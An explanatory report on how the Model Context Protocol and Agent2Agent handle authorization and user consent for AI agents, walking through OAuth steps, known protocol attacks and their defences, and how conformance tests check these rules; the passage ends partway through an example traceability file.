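# Authorization and consent flows in AI agent protocols as testable safety requirements

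## How an AI agent is given permission to act

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that other programs offer, with little or no human input between calls. A tool might read a mailbox, move a file or pay an invoice. The mailbox, file and bank account belong to somebody, so the services that hold them need a way to determine which program may do what, and for whom. This process is called authorization, and the part of it in which a person agrees is called consent.

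For agents, much of this now runs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it, saying that every new data source required its own custom implementation. With MCP, a file service can build one connection that any application supporting the protocol can use. In their July release announcement, the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but the protocol is clearly no longer niche, since the connector directory described in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists over 950 servers. The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol,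 2026).

### A file service and a request to delete duplicates

Suppose a user keeps several years of documents with an online file service and also uses an assistant, a chat application with a language model in it. She connects the assistant to the file service and asks it to find and delete the duplicate files.

In MCP, the assistant, which is the application the user sees, is called the host. It contains a client, the component that implements the protocol, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools. In this example, the file service runs the server, which offers one tool that lists files and another that deletes a file. An authorization server signs the user in, asks for her consent and issues the credentials that the client will need. The file service may run the authorization server itself or have another company run it.

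Real deployments can have more components than this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes environments with several clients, servers and authorization servers, with databases and internal services behind them, often in different organizations.

Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host keeps the full conversation, and a server receives only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that if a user asks an agent to delete duplicate files, the file service receives a call to delete a particular file without the user's original request. Its developers could make it compare two files, but it has no way to determine that the user asked only about duplicates.

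### Access without the password

The assistant needs a way to prove to the file service that it acts for the user. Users once commonly gave outside programs their passwords for this purpose. OAuth, the standard that MCP builds on, replaced that practice. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The outside program had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit that access to certain data or a certain period. She could not shut out one program without changing the password, which shut out all the others too. Anyone who broke into one of the programs got the password and all the data it protected.

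In Hardt's example, a printing service needs somebody's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner signs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, without giving the printing service her password. The authorization server then gives the printing service an access token, a credential the service sends with its requests to show what it may do. Each token has a limited lifetime and one or more scopes, which are named permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses files:read and files:write as example scopes, and they fit the file service well enough. This section assumes that files:write covers deletion.

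In MCP, the file service's server takes the place of the photo site, the client inside the assistant takes the place of the printing service, and the user is still the owner. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that requires no token does not violate the protocol. The OAuth procedure is meant for servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that runs as a local program on the user's computer and exchanges messages directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment on that computer.

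An agent also differs from a printing service in a way that OAuth's designers had no reason to consider in 2012. The printing service was written to print photos, so the owner can make a fair guess at what it will do with access to them. In MCP, the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model picks which tool to call, and when, from its reading of the user's request and the context. The token limits what the client may do, but what the client does within that limit depends on the model's choices each time.

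### Connecting, granting scopes, confirming

A developer who claims that "the user consented" to a deletion could mean any of three things, and they are worth prising apart.

Connecting the assistant to the file service means deciding that it may use the service at all. The user usually makes this decision once, before the assistant first accesses her files, by pressing a button in the assistant and signing in at the authorization server. But Anthropic describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorizes a connector for a whole organization, and employees find it already connected when they first log in. A user at such a company may never have seen a consent page for the files she works with. OAuth allowed for this from early on. Hardt writes that the authorization server can get its decision "by asking the resource owner or by establishing approval via other means".

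The scopes granted to an assistant determine what it may do once it is connected. The authorization server defines the available scopes, and the client chooses which to request. The MCP specification recommends that the client request only those its intended operations need. The user then approves or refuses the request, but can grant only permissions that others have defined. If a service offers only files:read and files:write, for example, the user cannot grant permission only to delete duplicates. Even after the user approves, the authorization server may issue a token with narrower scope than the client requested, provided it tells the client.

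Connecting and granting scopes usually happen on the same page with the same click, so people treat them as one step. That click gives connection consent, the user's one-time approval for a client to use a service with certain scopes. But a client can also request more scopes after it has connected. Suppose the assistant began with only files:read, which is enough to list the files and look for copies. When it first tries to delete a file, the server refuses and returns files:write as the missing scope, and the client sends the user back to the authorization server for a wider token. Although the approval page appears because of one deletion, the user is approving the scope, and the new token works for every file in the account that files:write covers.

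The grant does not necessarily end when the access token expires. An authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token. This suits agents, which, as Tabata points out, can keep working across several systems long after the user's first interaction with them. It also lengthens the time between the user's consent and the agent's actions on their files.

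Confirming is the only one of the three decisions that concerns a particular file. Action confirmation is the user's approval of one action just before the agent carries it out. For example, the assistant shows the name of the file it is about to delete, and the user allows or refuses the deletion. Whoever builds or configures the host largely decides whether she is asked. The Model Context Protocol architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. The page on tools recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of that interaction open. One assistant might ask about every file, another might show forty file names above a single button, and a third might ask nothing because the user once ticked a box marked "always allow".

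Since the July 2026 revision, servers have had a standard way to ask for confirmation during a call without holding a connection open, so the file service can also ask the user to confirm an action. In a draft extension for moving files, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers published in November 2026 and still describe as experimental, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer may go ahead, so a rule written in advance replaces the user's confirmation.

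### What a conformance test can check

A protocol specification sets rules for programs that different people write, and a conformance test checks whether one of those programs follows them. The significance of a failed test depends on how strict the rule is. Internet standards use fixed words to indicate how strict each rule is, and the Model Context Protocol specification adopts those words.

The definitions come from Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something truly optional. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, later made explicit that the words carry these meanings only in capitals. This matters for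 the protocol's own architecture page, which has a line that servers "Must respect security constraints". Only the first letter of that "Must" is a capital, so the word doesn't carry the defined meaning, and the sentence would be hard to test even if it did.

Under the Model Context Protocol authorization specification, a server MUST respond to an invalid or expired token with status code 401, the web's standard code for a request that lacks valid credentials. A tester can check this by sending the file service a deletion request with an expired token. A 401 response is a pass and anything else is a fail, so nobody has to read the server's code or interview its developers. Rules of this kind are protocol-observable, meaning that the other party can detect a violation from messages, status codes, redirects or similar outward effects.

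Conformance tests are in regular use. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the official Ruby software kit, a library on which developers build clients and servers, reached a 100% conformance pass rate on both versions of the specification that count towards its score. The score is good evidence about how the library handles the tested cases, but weaker evidence about what developers build with it.

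User confirmation is weaker on both counts. It is a SHOULD, so an assistant that deletes files without asking can still conform if its makers had valid reasons and weighed them, which no outside test can check. Confirmation is also hard to observe. The sample tool call in the Model Context Protocol release announcement contains the tool's name, its arguments, the protocol version and some details of the client, but nothing that shows the file service whether a person approved the call. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, and recommends that implementers build consent into their own applications. Bradner's guidance would have allowed a MUST, which it reserves for what programs need in order to work together and for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, as deleting somebody's files could. But testers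 still could not see whether an assistant had broken the rule, so everyone would have to rely on the maker's word.

### The question

Suppose the authorization flow works correctly. The user signed in at the genuine authorization server and granted `files:write`, and the server rejects expired tokens and tokens meant for other services. While going through her documents, the model finds two contracts with nearly the same name and size, one of which is the signed copy. It misclassifies them as duplicates and calls the tool to delete the signed one. The assistant shows her the file name in a list of forty, and she approves the deletion. The server checks that the token is valid and grants sufficient permission, then deletes the file, as the specification requires.

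If developers implement all of these steps correctly, and every step that has a test passes it, they have shown that a program with no token, or with a token for another service, could not have accessed the contract. That is some protection, but it did not prevent the loss of the contract.

Some people who work on agent authorization want the authorization flow to be a pass-or-fail requirement for any agent that touches other people's accounts, because its rules are exact enough to test. Others would build user confirmation into the protocol, so that a risky action cannot go ahead until a person has answered. Others are more sceptical, because they think the most worrying harm happens within granted permissions, as in the case of the contract, where every authorization check correctly allowed the damaging action. Still others want a fixed rule or a second model to check each action before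 it runs, whether or not a person is watching.

One person can hold several or all four of these views. Somebody may think that a server that fails its authorization tests should not have access to anyone's files, and also that passing reveals little about which files the agent will delete. People mostly disagree about how much to rely on each measure. The answer depends on whether the tests catch the flaws that researchers find in real servers, and whether people facing a confirmation prompt stop the wrong actions.

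## The authorization flow of the Model Context Protocol, step by step

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, did not require an authorization flow that anyone could test. Developers who wanted to protect a server made their own arrangements. In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines the original OAuth standard with later security fixes. Under that revision, a client first looked for a metadata document, a machine-readable description of a service's settings. If it found none, it used fixed paths at the server's own address for authorization, tokens and registration. This default suited a small service with its own sign-in page better than a company whose staff already signed in somewhere else.

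The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol separated the role of the server from that of the authorization server, which another company could run. When a server refused a request, its response now pointed to a document naming its authorization server. Servers also had to check each token's audience, which is the service it was issued for. The November 2025 revision added client ID metadata documents, which let a client identify itself to an authorization server it has never dealt with before.

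The maintainers' release-candidate post for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lists six changes that harden authorization. Three require clients to check which authorization server a reply came from, use each set of credentials only with the authorization server that issued it, and state whether they are desktop or web applications when they register dynamically. The other three only document or clarify how to request refresh tokens, how scopes accumulate and where metadata is kept. The official changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), omits these three.

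No later revision of the Model Context Protocol had appeared by late November 2026. The maintainers had originally aimed to publish the next release in December, and their draft still had July's authorization rules at the end of October.

### A request without a token

Suppose the user from the file-service example has just added the service to her assistant. The client sends a request to list her files, with no token, and the server refuses it:

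```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
    resource_metadata="(address of the file service's metadata document)"
```

"Bearer" is the type of token the server accepts, so called because anyone who holds the token can use it. The scope value is the permission required to list files. The last line gives the address of a document about the server, which the client needs next.

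This refusal blocks the simplest attack, in which a program with no token asks for somebody's files. It also starts the rest of the flow. If the server answers with some other error, a client that follows the rules may not find out where to send the user.

### Finding the authorization server

The client fetches the file service's metadata document, which must name at least one authorization server. If it names several, the client chooses one. An MCP server may omit the document's address from its refusal, but it must then publish the document at a standard location under its own address, and every client must be able to look there.

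The client then fetches the authorization server's own metadata document, which lists the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens. Its location depends on whether the server follows OAuth or OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, so clients have to try the possible locations in a fixed order.

Each authorization server is identified by a web address called its issuer identifier. The client uses this identifier to build the address of the server's metadata document. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* requires the issuer listed in that document to be identical to the one the client used. If the client fetches a document from attacker.example that lists honest.example as the issuer, it must discard it. Without this check, an attacker could publish their own token address under an honest server's name.

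A tester can run this case in a few minutes by serving a client a document with a false issuer and observing whether the client continues. The check can't establish whether the named authorization server is trustworthy, because the MCP server supplies the name and a dishonest MCP server can name an untrustworthy authorization server.

### Introducing the client

Before the client can send the user to a consent page, it needs a client ID that identifies it to the authorization server. When OAuth was new, a developer could register a program by hand with the few services it used. This no longer works when any assistant might connect to any server. In a post on client registration, the Model Context Protocol maintainers said that registering every client with every authorization server was impossible.

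Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for client registration methods. A client should use an ID that was manually registered in advance if it has one. Otherwise, it should use a client ID metadata document, then dynamic client registration, and, as a last resort, ask the user to enter the client's details.

A client ID metadata document is a file that the assistant's developer puts on their own website. The file's address is the client ID. The file contains at least that ID, the client's name and its redirect addresses, where the user's browser may return after she consents. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly and that the redirect address in the request is listed in the file.

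Suppose an attacker sends the user a link to a real consent page in the assistant's name, but with his own redirect address. If the authorization server sent her browser to that address, he could show her a phishing page or collect the code that her approval produced. The exact-match rule requires the server to refuse his request, and he can't add his address to the list because he doesn't control the developer's website.

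The protection is weaker for programs installed on a computer. Their redirect address is usually localhost, which on every computer means "this computer", so another program on the same laptop could use the assistant's client ID and wait at that address for the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It requires authorization servers to display the redirect hostname clearly and recommends an extra warning when localhost is the only address. The user must then decide whether to continue, and may not know what localhost means.

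Fetching the file also creates a new risk because the authorization server opens web addresses that strangers give it. An attacker could supply an address inside the operator's network and make the server send requests there. The specification only recommends that operators consider this risk.

Dynamic client registration lets a client that is new to an authorization server send its own details and receive an ID. The method does not tie the name the client gives to a website that somebody controls. The July revision deprecates this method, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Some authorization servers assumed that every new client was a web application and rejected desktop programs for using localhost. To fix this common problem, the maintainers now require clients to state which type they are.

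Clients that store registration credentials must link them to the authorization server that issued them and never send them to another. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the file service could name his own authorization server in its metadata, and the client would send him credentials issued by a different server.

### Protecting the code with a verifier and a challenge

After the user consents, the authorization server sends an authorization code through her browser. The client exchanges this temporary string for an access token, which doesn't pass through the browser. The code can leak because it travels in a web address that the browser or another program on the computer may expose.

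Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a leaked code useless to a thief. For each new attempt, the client generates a random string of at least 43 characters, called the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

```
challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( verifier ) )
```

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any text into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random text from that value. BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The PKCE standard, RFC 7636, gives an example in which a verifier that begins `dBjftJeZ` produces a challenge that begins `E9Melhoa`.

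The client keeps the verifier and sends only the challenge through the user's browser. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it later issues. To exchange the code, the client sends the verifier directly to the authorization server, which hashes it and compares the result with the stored challenge. An attacker who copies the code, and even the challenge, still doesn't have the verifier.

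PKCE also blocks code injection, in which an attacker starts a session with the genuine client and inserts a victim's stolen authorization code into it. The client sends the verifier from the attacker's session, which does not match the challenge that the authorization server stored with the victim's code, so the exchange fails.

In an older variant of PKCE, the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who reads the first request learns the verifier. MCP clients must use the hashed variant, S256, whenever they are technically capable of it. They must also check the authorization server's metadata for a list of supported PKCE methods and refuse to continue if the list is missing. This rule is easy to test, because a tester only has to remove the list from a test server's metadata and see whether the client stops.

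### The consent page

The client now opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the client ID, the redirect address, the scopes, the challenge and a resource parameter, which is the address of the MCP server the token is for. In the example, that server is the file service.

The resource parameter lets the authorization server issue a token for the file service alone. Clients must send it in this request and again when they exchange the code, whether or not the authorization server supports it. An authorization server that ignores it may issue a token that isn't tied to any particular service, even though the client has followed the protocol.

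The user signs in, sees a page with the assistant's name on it and approves. To the user, this is the whole authorization flow, and it is the part MCP specifies least. The Model Context Protocol specification places the implementation details of the authorization server outside its scope. It has rules about redirect addresses and the hostname on the page, but none on whether a button marked "Continue" is clear enough or whether the page should explain that `files:write` covers deletion.

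MCP has a rule for one case in which the user might see no consent page. Some MCP servers are go-betweens that pass requests on to another company's service. A go-between may use a single client ID for all the assistants that connect to it. Once a user has approved that ID, the other company's authorization server may skip its consent page later. An attacker can register a client with the go-between and send the user a link. If the user opens the link and the consent page is skipped, the authorization code goes to the attacker.

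Security researchers call this a confused deputy, because a program with real authority ends up using it for the wrong person. To prevent this, MCP requires a go-between of this kind to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding her to the other company. The attacker's link then opens a page she didn't expect, showing a client name the attacker chose, and she can refuse if she reads it.

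### Which server sent the code?

PKCE fails if the client sends the verifier to an attacker. A mix-up attack, which researchers found in OAuth years before MCP existed, causes the client to do this.

Suppose an attacker runs a recipe service and its authorization server, and the user connects her assistant to the service. The client opens her browser at the attacker's authorization server, which immediately redirects it to the file service's legitimate authorization server with a new request for access to her files. The attacker's server copies the assistant's client ID and the challenge into this request. She sees a genuine page from a company she knows, and approves. The legitimate server sends its code back to the client. But the client started this attempt with the attacker's server, so it sends the code and the verifier to the attacker, who exchanges them for a token to her files.

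*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the defence that became part of the July revision. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer of its chosen authorization server. The reply containing the code should also include a value called `iss`, which gives the issuer of the server that sent the reply. In the recipe example, the client has recorded the attacker's issuer but receives the file service's, so it must stop before sending the code anywhere.

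The client compares the values character by character, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference. If the values differ and the reply contains an error message, the client must not display it, since an attacker might have written it. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the reply if the metadata of the authorization server it chose advertises that the server always sends `iss`, and otherwise proceeds.

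That last case leaves a gap because clients must check `iss`, but sending it is only a SHOULD for authorization servers. In the recipe example, the chosen server belongs to the attacker, who can leave the advertisement out of his metadata. If the file service's honest authorization server also omits `iss`, the client has nothing to compare and continues. So even when a user's assistant makes the required check, she is protected only if the honest server sends `iss`.

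Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July revision as turning the lessons of earlier failures into "non-negotiable requirements". That is fair for clients but a little generous for authorization servers, because the maintainers expect to make `iss` compulsory only in a later revision. They have reason to hurry, because they write in their release-candidate post that this kind of attack is more prevalent when one client connects to many servers, which is how people normally use MCP.

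Clients should also put a random `state` value in the original request and discard any reply that doesn't return it. This makes it hard for an attacker to get a client to accept a reply to a request the client never made.

### Exchanging the code and checking the audience

If the issuer matches, the client sends the code, the verifier and the resource parameter to the authorization server without going through the browser. The client receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token. It then puts the access token in a header of every request to the file service. It must never put the token in the web address, because web addresses often end up in logs.

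The file service must check that a token was issued for it, as well as that the token is genuine and current. Suppose the recipe service and the file service rely on the same authorization server. The recipe service receives the user's recipe token with every request, so a dishonest operator could try that token on the file service. The token is genuine, comes from the right authorization server, and belongs to the right user, but the file service must reject it because its audience is the recipe service.

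The same rule applies when an MCP server calls another service. If the file service keeps its data with a storage company, it must obtain a separate token for that company and must not pass on the token it received from the assistant, which was meant for the file service.

Audience validation is a good candidate for a conformance test, since a tester can send an MCP server a valid token issued for another service and look for a 401. But if the authorization server ignores the resource parameter, the MCP server must verify by other means that the token was meant for it, and the Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how.

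An audience check cannot stop a thief who steals a token issued for the file service, because his requests look just like the assistant's. The protocol limits the damage mostly by limiting how long a stolen token works. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as most desktop programs, they must replace a refresh token whenever the client uses it. A stronger defence, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a cryptographic key the client holds, so a copied token is useless without the key. The Model Context Protocol maintainers list DPoP among their priorities for coming releases.

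### From reading to deleting

The client has to decide which scopes to request at the start. If the server's first refusal includes a scope, as in the example above, the client should request that one. Otherwise, it should request every scope in the `scopes_supported` list in the server's metadata. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but no program enforces this. If a developer lists scopes for everything the server can do and leaves the scope out of the refusal, a client that follows the rules will ask the user to grant all of them on her first visit.

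When the assistant tries to delete a duplicate with its `files:read` token, the token is valid but too narrow, so the server sends a different refusal:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    resource_metadata="(address of the file service's metadata document)",
    scope="files:write",
    error_description="Deleting a file requires write permission"
```

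The client then starts what the specification calls step-up authorization. It computes the union of the scopes that it requested earlier and the scopes in the refusal:

```
{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}
```

The client sends the user back to the authorization server with this larger set of scopes and, if she approves, retries the deletion with the new token. It should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

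The client requests the union because the server, when it refuses a request, needs to list only the scopes the current operation requires. If the client requested `files:write` alone, its new token might let it delete files but no longer list them, and it would have to send the user back to the consent page the next time she asked for a list. Servers should also name all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that she doesn't have to approve them one at a time.

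The drawback is that permissions accumulate. The specification describes how a client adds scopes, but no step for giving one up. Clients are supposed to request only what they need, and this one did on the first day, but the step-up rule keeps a scope needed for one task in every later request. If the user asks the assistant a month later to summarize a letter, and the grant is still in force, the assistant does so with a token that could delete every file in the account.

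A small difference in wording within the Model Context Protocol specification makes this slightly worse. The passage on choosing scopes has clients add new scopes to those "previously granted", while the step-up procedure has clients add them to those previously requested. If a user refuses one of the requested scopes, a client that follows the step-up procedure exactly will request that scope again the next time it needs a different one.

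Each new request contains the full set of scopes, so the authorization server could at least show the user all of them and point out which are new. MCP doesn't require this, because it doesn't specify what the consent page contains.

### Where the flow does not apply

The MCP specification makes authorization optional. Even when a server on the web supports it, the specification says only that the server SHOULD follow this flow, so the MUSTs in the steps above apply only if the server follows that recommendation. Anyone who wants to require the flow for servers that handle other people's files has to add that rule, because MCP doesn't include it.

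Local servers, which run on the user's own computer, should not use this flow. If such a server uses a key that the user pasted into a settings file, there may be no consent page or list of scopes, and the key's issuer determines how long it lasts. A tool that edits documents on a laptop is often a local server of this kind, and it can lose a contract file as completely as a file service can.

The flow also "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", as the Model Context Protocol maintainers write in their November 2026 roadmap. They add that the caller is increasingly an agent that runs in the cloud for a user who isn't present. That agent may also start other agents, which should get less authority than it has. For now, the maintainers say, servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens. They plan a standard way for an agent to prove its own identity or show that a user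 delegated authority to it, but the working group was still forming when they published the roadmap.

### When the employer consents

A bigger problem for companies is that each employee has to go through the flow separately for every MCP server they use. The security team has no central record of what employees approved. An employee may also pick a personal account on the sign-in page by mistake and connect it to a work tool.

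An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the authorization decision to the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. Carleton (2026) announced the extension as stable in June 2026 in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. An administrator decides which groups and roles may use which MCP servers. When an employee signs in to her assistant, the client obtains from the identity provider a signed statement of her identity, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. The client presents the ID-JAG to the authorization server of each MCP server and receives an ordinary access token in return, without a consent page.

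Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic supports it across its Claude applications, and servers from companies including Asana, Atlassian and Figma accept it. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* documentation describes a variant in which Claude issues the identity statement instead of the customer's identity provider. The authorization server then relies on Anthropic to vouch for the user.

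The case for the extension is fairly strong where the files belong to the company, since the company is then the right party to ask. A single policy considered by a security team may well protect those files better than many hurried approvals by employees. The extension's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, itself calls the user-driven model ideal for consumer applications, where individuals decide what can access their data.

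Under the extension, an administrator who grants `files:write` to a whole department grants it to each member's assistant the day that member first signs in. This includes people who only wanted help finding documents, and who would have seen a separate request under the standard flow before anything could be deleted. These users no longer give even the minimal consent of clicking once on a page. Any request to confirm a particular deletion would have to come from the assistant or the file service.

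### How Agent2Agent differs

MCP connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents to other agents, so that a travel agent from one company can pass a task to a booking agent from another. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Its approach to authorization is much looser than MCP's. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes the agent and lists the kinds of credentials it accepts, such as an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate. The two parties decide outside the protocol how the calling agent obtains the credential. The receiving agent must authenticate each request, and its developers decide what the caller may then do. If a task needs more credentials partway through, the receiving agent can mark it as waiting for authorization.

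This makes A2A easier to add to a company's existing systems, but it leaves much less to test. A tester can check that an agent refuses a request without credentials, but A2A has no common sequence like MCP's discovery, registration, PKCE and issuer check. Two agents can therefore both conform to A2A even if one gets its credentials through a careful OAuth flow and the other uses a key that somebody pasted into a file.

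## The case for making the flow a pass-or-fail requirement

MCP, unlike Agent2Agent, specifies the whole process for obtaining a token, and its maintainers now grade software partly on whether it follows that process. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect, is organizing tests of the same flow between products from different companies. Neither scheme blocks software that fails from accessing people's accounts, but the arguments behind both schemes are also the best available arguments for blocking it.

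### One text, many readings

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is written in English, and the developers of each software kit turn it into code. Specification Enhancement Proposal 2484, a March 2026 proposal from the MCP maintainers that ties changes in the specification to tests, says that "every translation is an opportunity for drift". When tests arrived late, they sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant kits behaved differently.

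The specification's two wordings of the step-up rule show how this can happen. Suppose the assistant asked for `files:read` and a second scope, `files:share`, and the user granted only the first. Later the assistant tries to delete a duplicate, and the file service names `files:write` as the missing scope. Two careful developers, each following a different passage, could write clients that send different requests:

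```
from scopes granted:    {files:read} ∪ {files:write}
from scopes requested:  {files:read, files:share} ∪ {files:write}
```

Each developer can point to a sentence that supports their version. But anyone who writes a test for this case has to decide which request is correct, and will probably notice that the text supports both. The maintainers consider this one benefit of testing, since an ambiguity is easier to fix before a change becomes final.

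A reference implementation in TypeScript proves that somebody can build the feature, but it gives a developer working in Rust little idea whether her own code is right. She can check that by running her code against a test.

Authorization is also better graded as pass or fail than as a percentage, because an attacker needs only one gap and can look for a client that has it. A client that passes nineteen of twenty checks but fails to compare issuers would still give the attacker the authorization code and the verifier in a mix-up attack, just as a client that fails half the checks would.

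The OpenID Foundation considers a company that buys its assistant from one vendor and a gateway, which passes requests on to many servers, from another. If everyone implements the standards correctly, the Foundation says, the company can choose freely and "expect the security properties to hold". Without a common test, it would have to examine every combination. Ten clients and fifty servers make 500 pairs, whereas checking each product once against the same rules takes sixty tests. This saving depends on the tests covering the rules that matter.

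### How the official suite works

The *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, a test suite from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, simulates the other party in an exchange. To test a client, it starts a mock server, launches the client with that server's address, and records the messages that follow. It then checks them against the rules for the chosen scenario, such as registering with an unfamiliar authorization server.

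For authorization scenarios, the suite also starts a mock authorization server, according to the documentation for *testclient* (2026), a small program written to run against the suite. The suite identifies the scenario to the client and supplies any credentials the client should already have. The client then goes through the OAuth flow without a browser window. No person reads a consent page, so these tests can't show whether a real user would understand one.

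The tester controls both mock servers and can make them misbehave. To test the issuer rule, for example, the tester could have the mock authorization server return a code with the wrong `iss` value. If the client sends the code anyway, it fails the test. If the client sends nothing, it may have noticed the wrong value or it may have crashed, so a good test also needs a run with the correct value, in which the client has to finish the flow.

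To test a running server, the suite connects to it as a client, sends scripted requests and checks the responses. For both client and server tests, it saves a file listing each check and its result.

One published record, from the Java MCP software development kit (SDK), lists 178 checks passed, one failed and one warning across 14 scenarios. The SDK does not implement OAuth itself but lets developers attach an implementation. The tested client used one from Spring, a widely used set of Java libraries, so a developer who attaches different OAuth code can't rely on these results.

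Developers often run such a suite automatically whenever they change their code. Since a kit may not pass everything yet, they can give the suite a list of expected failures. A run then succeeds despite those failures, but it stops with an error if an unlisted scenario fails or a listed one starts to pass. The second condition makes developers keep the list up to date. This is sensible while they are still building the kit, but it means that a project's latest run may be marked green despite known failures.

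The PHP kit is an extreme case. Its developers report in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* that it failed 38 of 39 scored authorization scenarios in an official audit in August 2026. They had declared all 38 failures in advance, but the audit still counted them, so the kit's client score was 20%.

### A token for the wrong service, from rule to verdict

Suppose a tester wants to check that the file service returns a 401 when it receives a token issued for the recipe service, as the audience rule requires.

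The tester needs two genuine tokens, so she runs her own authorization server and configures a test copy of the file service to trust it. Both tokens have the same user, scope, issuer and expiry time. They differ only in their audience:

```
token A:  issuer = auth.example    scope = files:read    audience = files.example
token B:  issuer = auth.example    scope = files:read    audience = recipes.example
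```

She sends the same file-listing request twice, first with token A and then with token B. Both tokens have valid signatures and neither has expired, so a server that checks only signature and expiry will accept both.

| Response to token A | Response to token B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| List of files | 401 | Pass |
| List of files | List of files | Fail, because the server ignores the audience |
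| 401 | 401 | No verdict, because the server refuses even the right token |
| List of files | 500, a general server error | Fail, although no files leaked |

The test includes Token A because of the third row. Without it, a server that refused everyone would look secure. The fourth row is a failure even though the attacker got nothing, because a client depends on the 401 as the signal to get a new token, and a server that crashes on a foreign token today may handle it differently after the next update.

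The main attraction of a pass-or-fail rule is that the verdict is exact and two testers should reach the same one. But this test shows only that the file service rejected one foreign token on a request to list files. If the service's developers wrote separate code for deletion, the tester also needs to send token B with a deletion request.

It is less clear that the official suite makes this check. Its documentation lists a set of authorization tests for clients but none for servers. Its example server scenarios cover starting a connection and using tools, resources and prompts. The command for testing a server takes the server's address but has no option for supplying a token, so it would be hard for a tester to send a foreign one. The PHP audit shows the same imbalance, since the kit's server scored 100% while its client failed almost every authorization scenario.

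That is a weakness in the current case, because the server holds the files, but it seems fixable. The check above needs a test authorization server, which the suite already has for clients, and a way to make the server under test trust it.

### No final change without a test

The test suite can support a pass-or-fail requirement only if it keeps up with the specification. Otherwise, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out in SEP-2484, a software development kit could score 100% while lacking major features. The proposal makes a test part of each change to the specification. The official index now lists SEP-2484 as final, so it governs how other proposals become final.

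A proposal is accepted when the core maintainers agree that the feature belongs in the protocol, and it becomes final later. A proposal that changes observable behaviour now has to meet three requirements between those stages. Someone must add a test scenario to the suite, labelled with the proposal's number, and a traceability file that accounts for each of the proposal's requirements. The reference implementation must then pass the scenario. The maintainers ask for the tests after acceptance because tests written earlier would be wasted whenever they rejected a feature.

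Everything turns on what counts as observable. Under SEP-2484, it is behaviour that the other party can detect in one of three ways:

- in the messages themselves
- in side effects of the connection, such as status codes, headers, OAuth redirects, or the opening and closing of the connection
- for local programs, in what the program writes to its output or the code it returns when it exits

The definition depends on whether the other party can detect a change, regardless of how important the change is. The maintainers considered requiring tests only for "major" changes but rejected the idea because people would argue over which changes were major. It is easier to settle whether a change can be detected. As a result, the rule may not cover some very important requirements. For example, the maintainers exempt security recommendations about how to harden a program internally.

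The traceability file must have a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification section. A MAY needs no row. Each row names either a check or a reason for leaving the requirement out. An invented and simplified file for the July change on issuers might contain these rows:

```
requirements:
  - text: client MUST compare iss with the issuer it recorded
    check: rejects-wrong-issuer

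  - text: authorization server SHOULD include iss in its reply
    excluded: suite cannot yet test authorization servers
    issue: (link to the planned work)

  - text: client MUST NOT display the error message after a mismatch
    excluded: concerns what the client shows on screen
```

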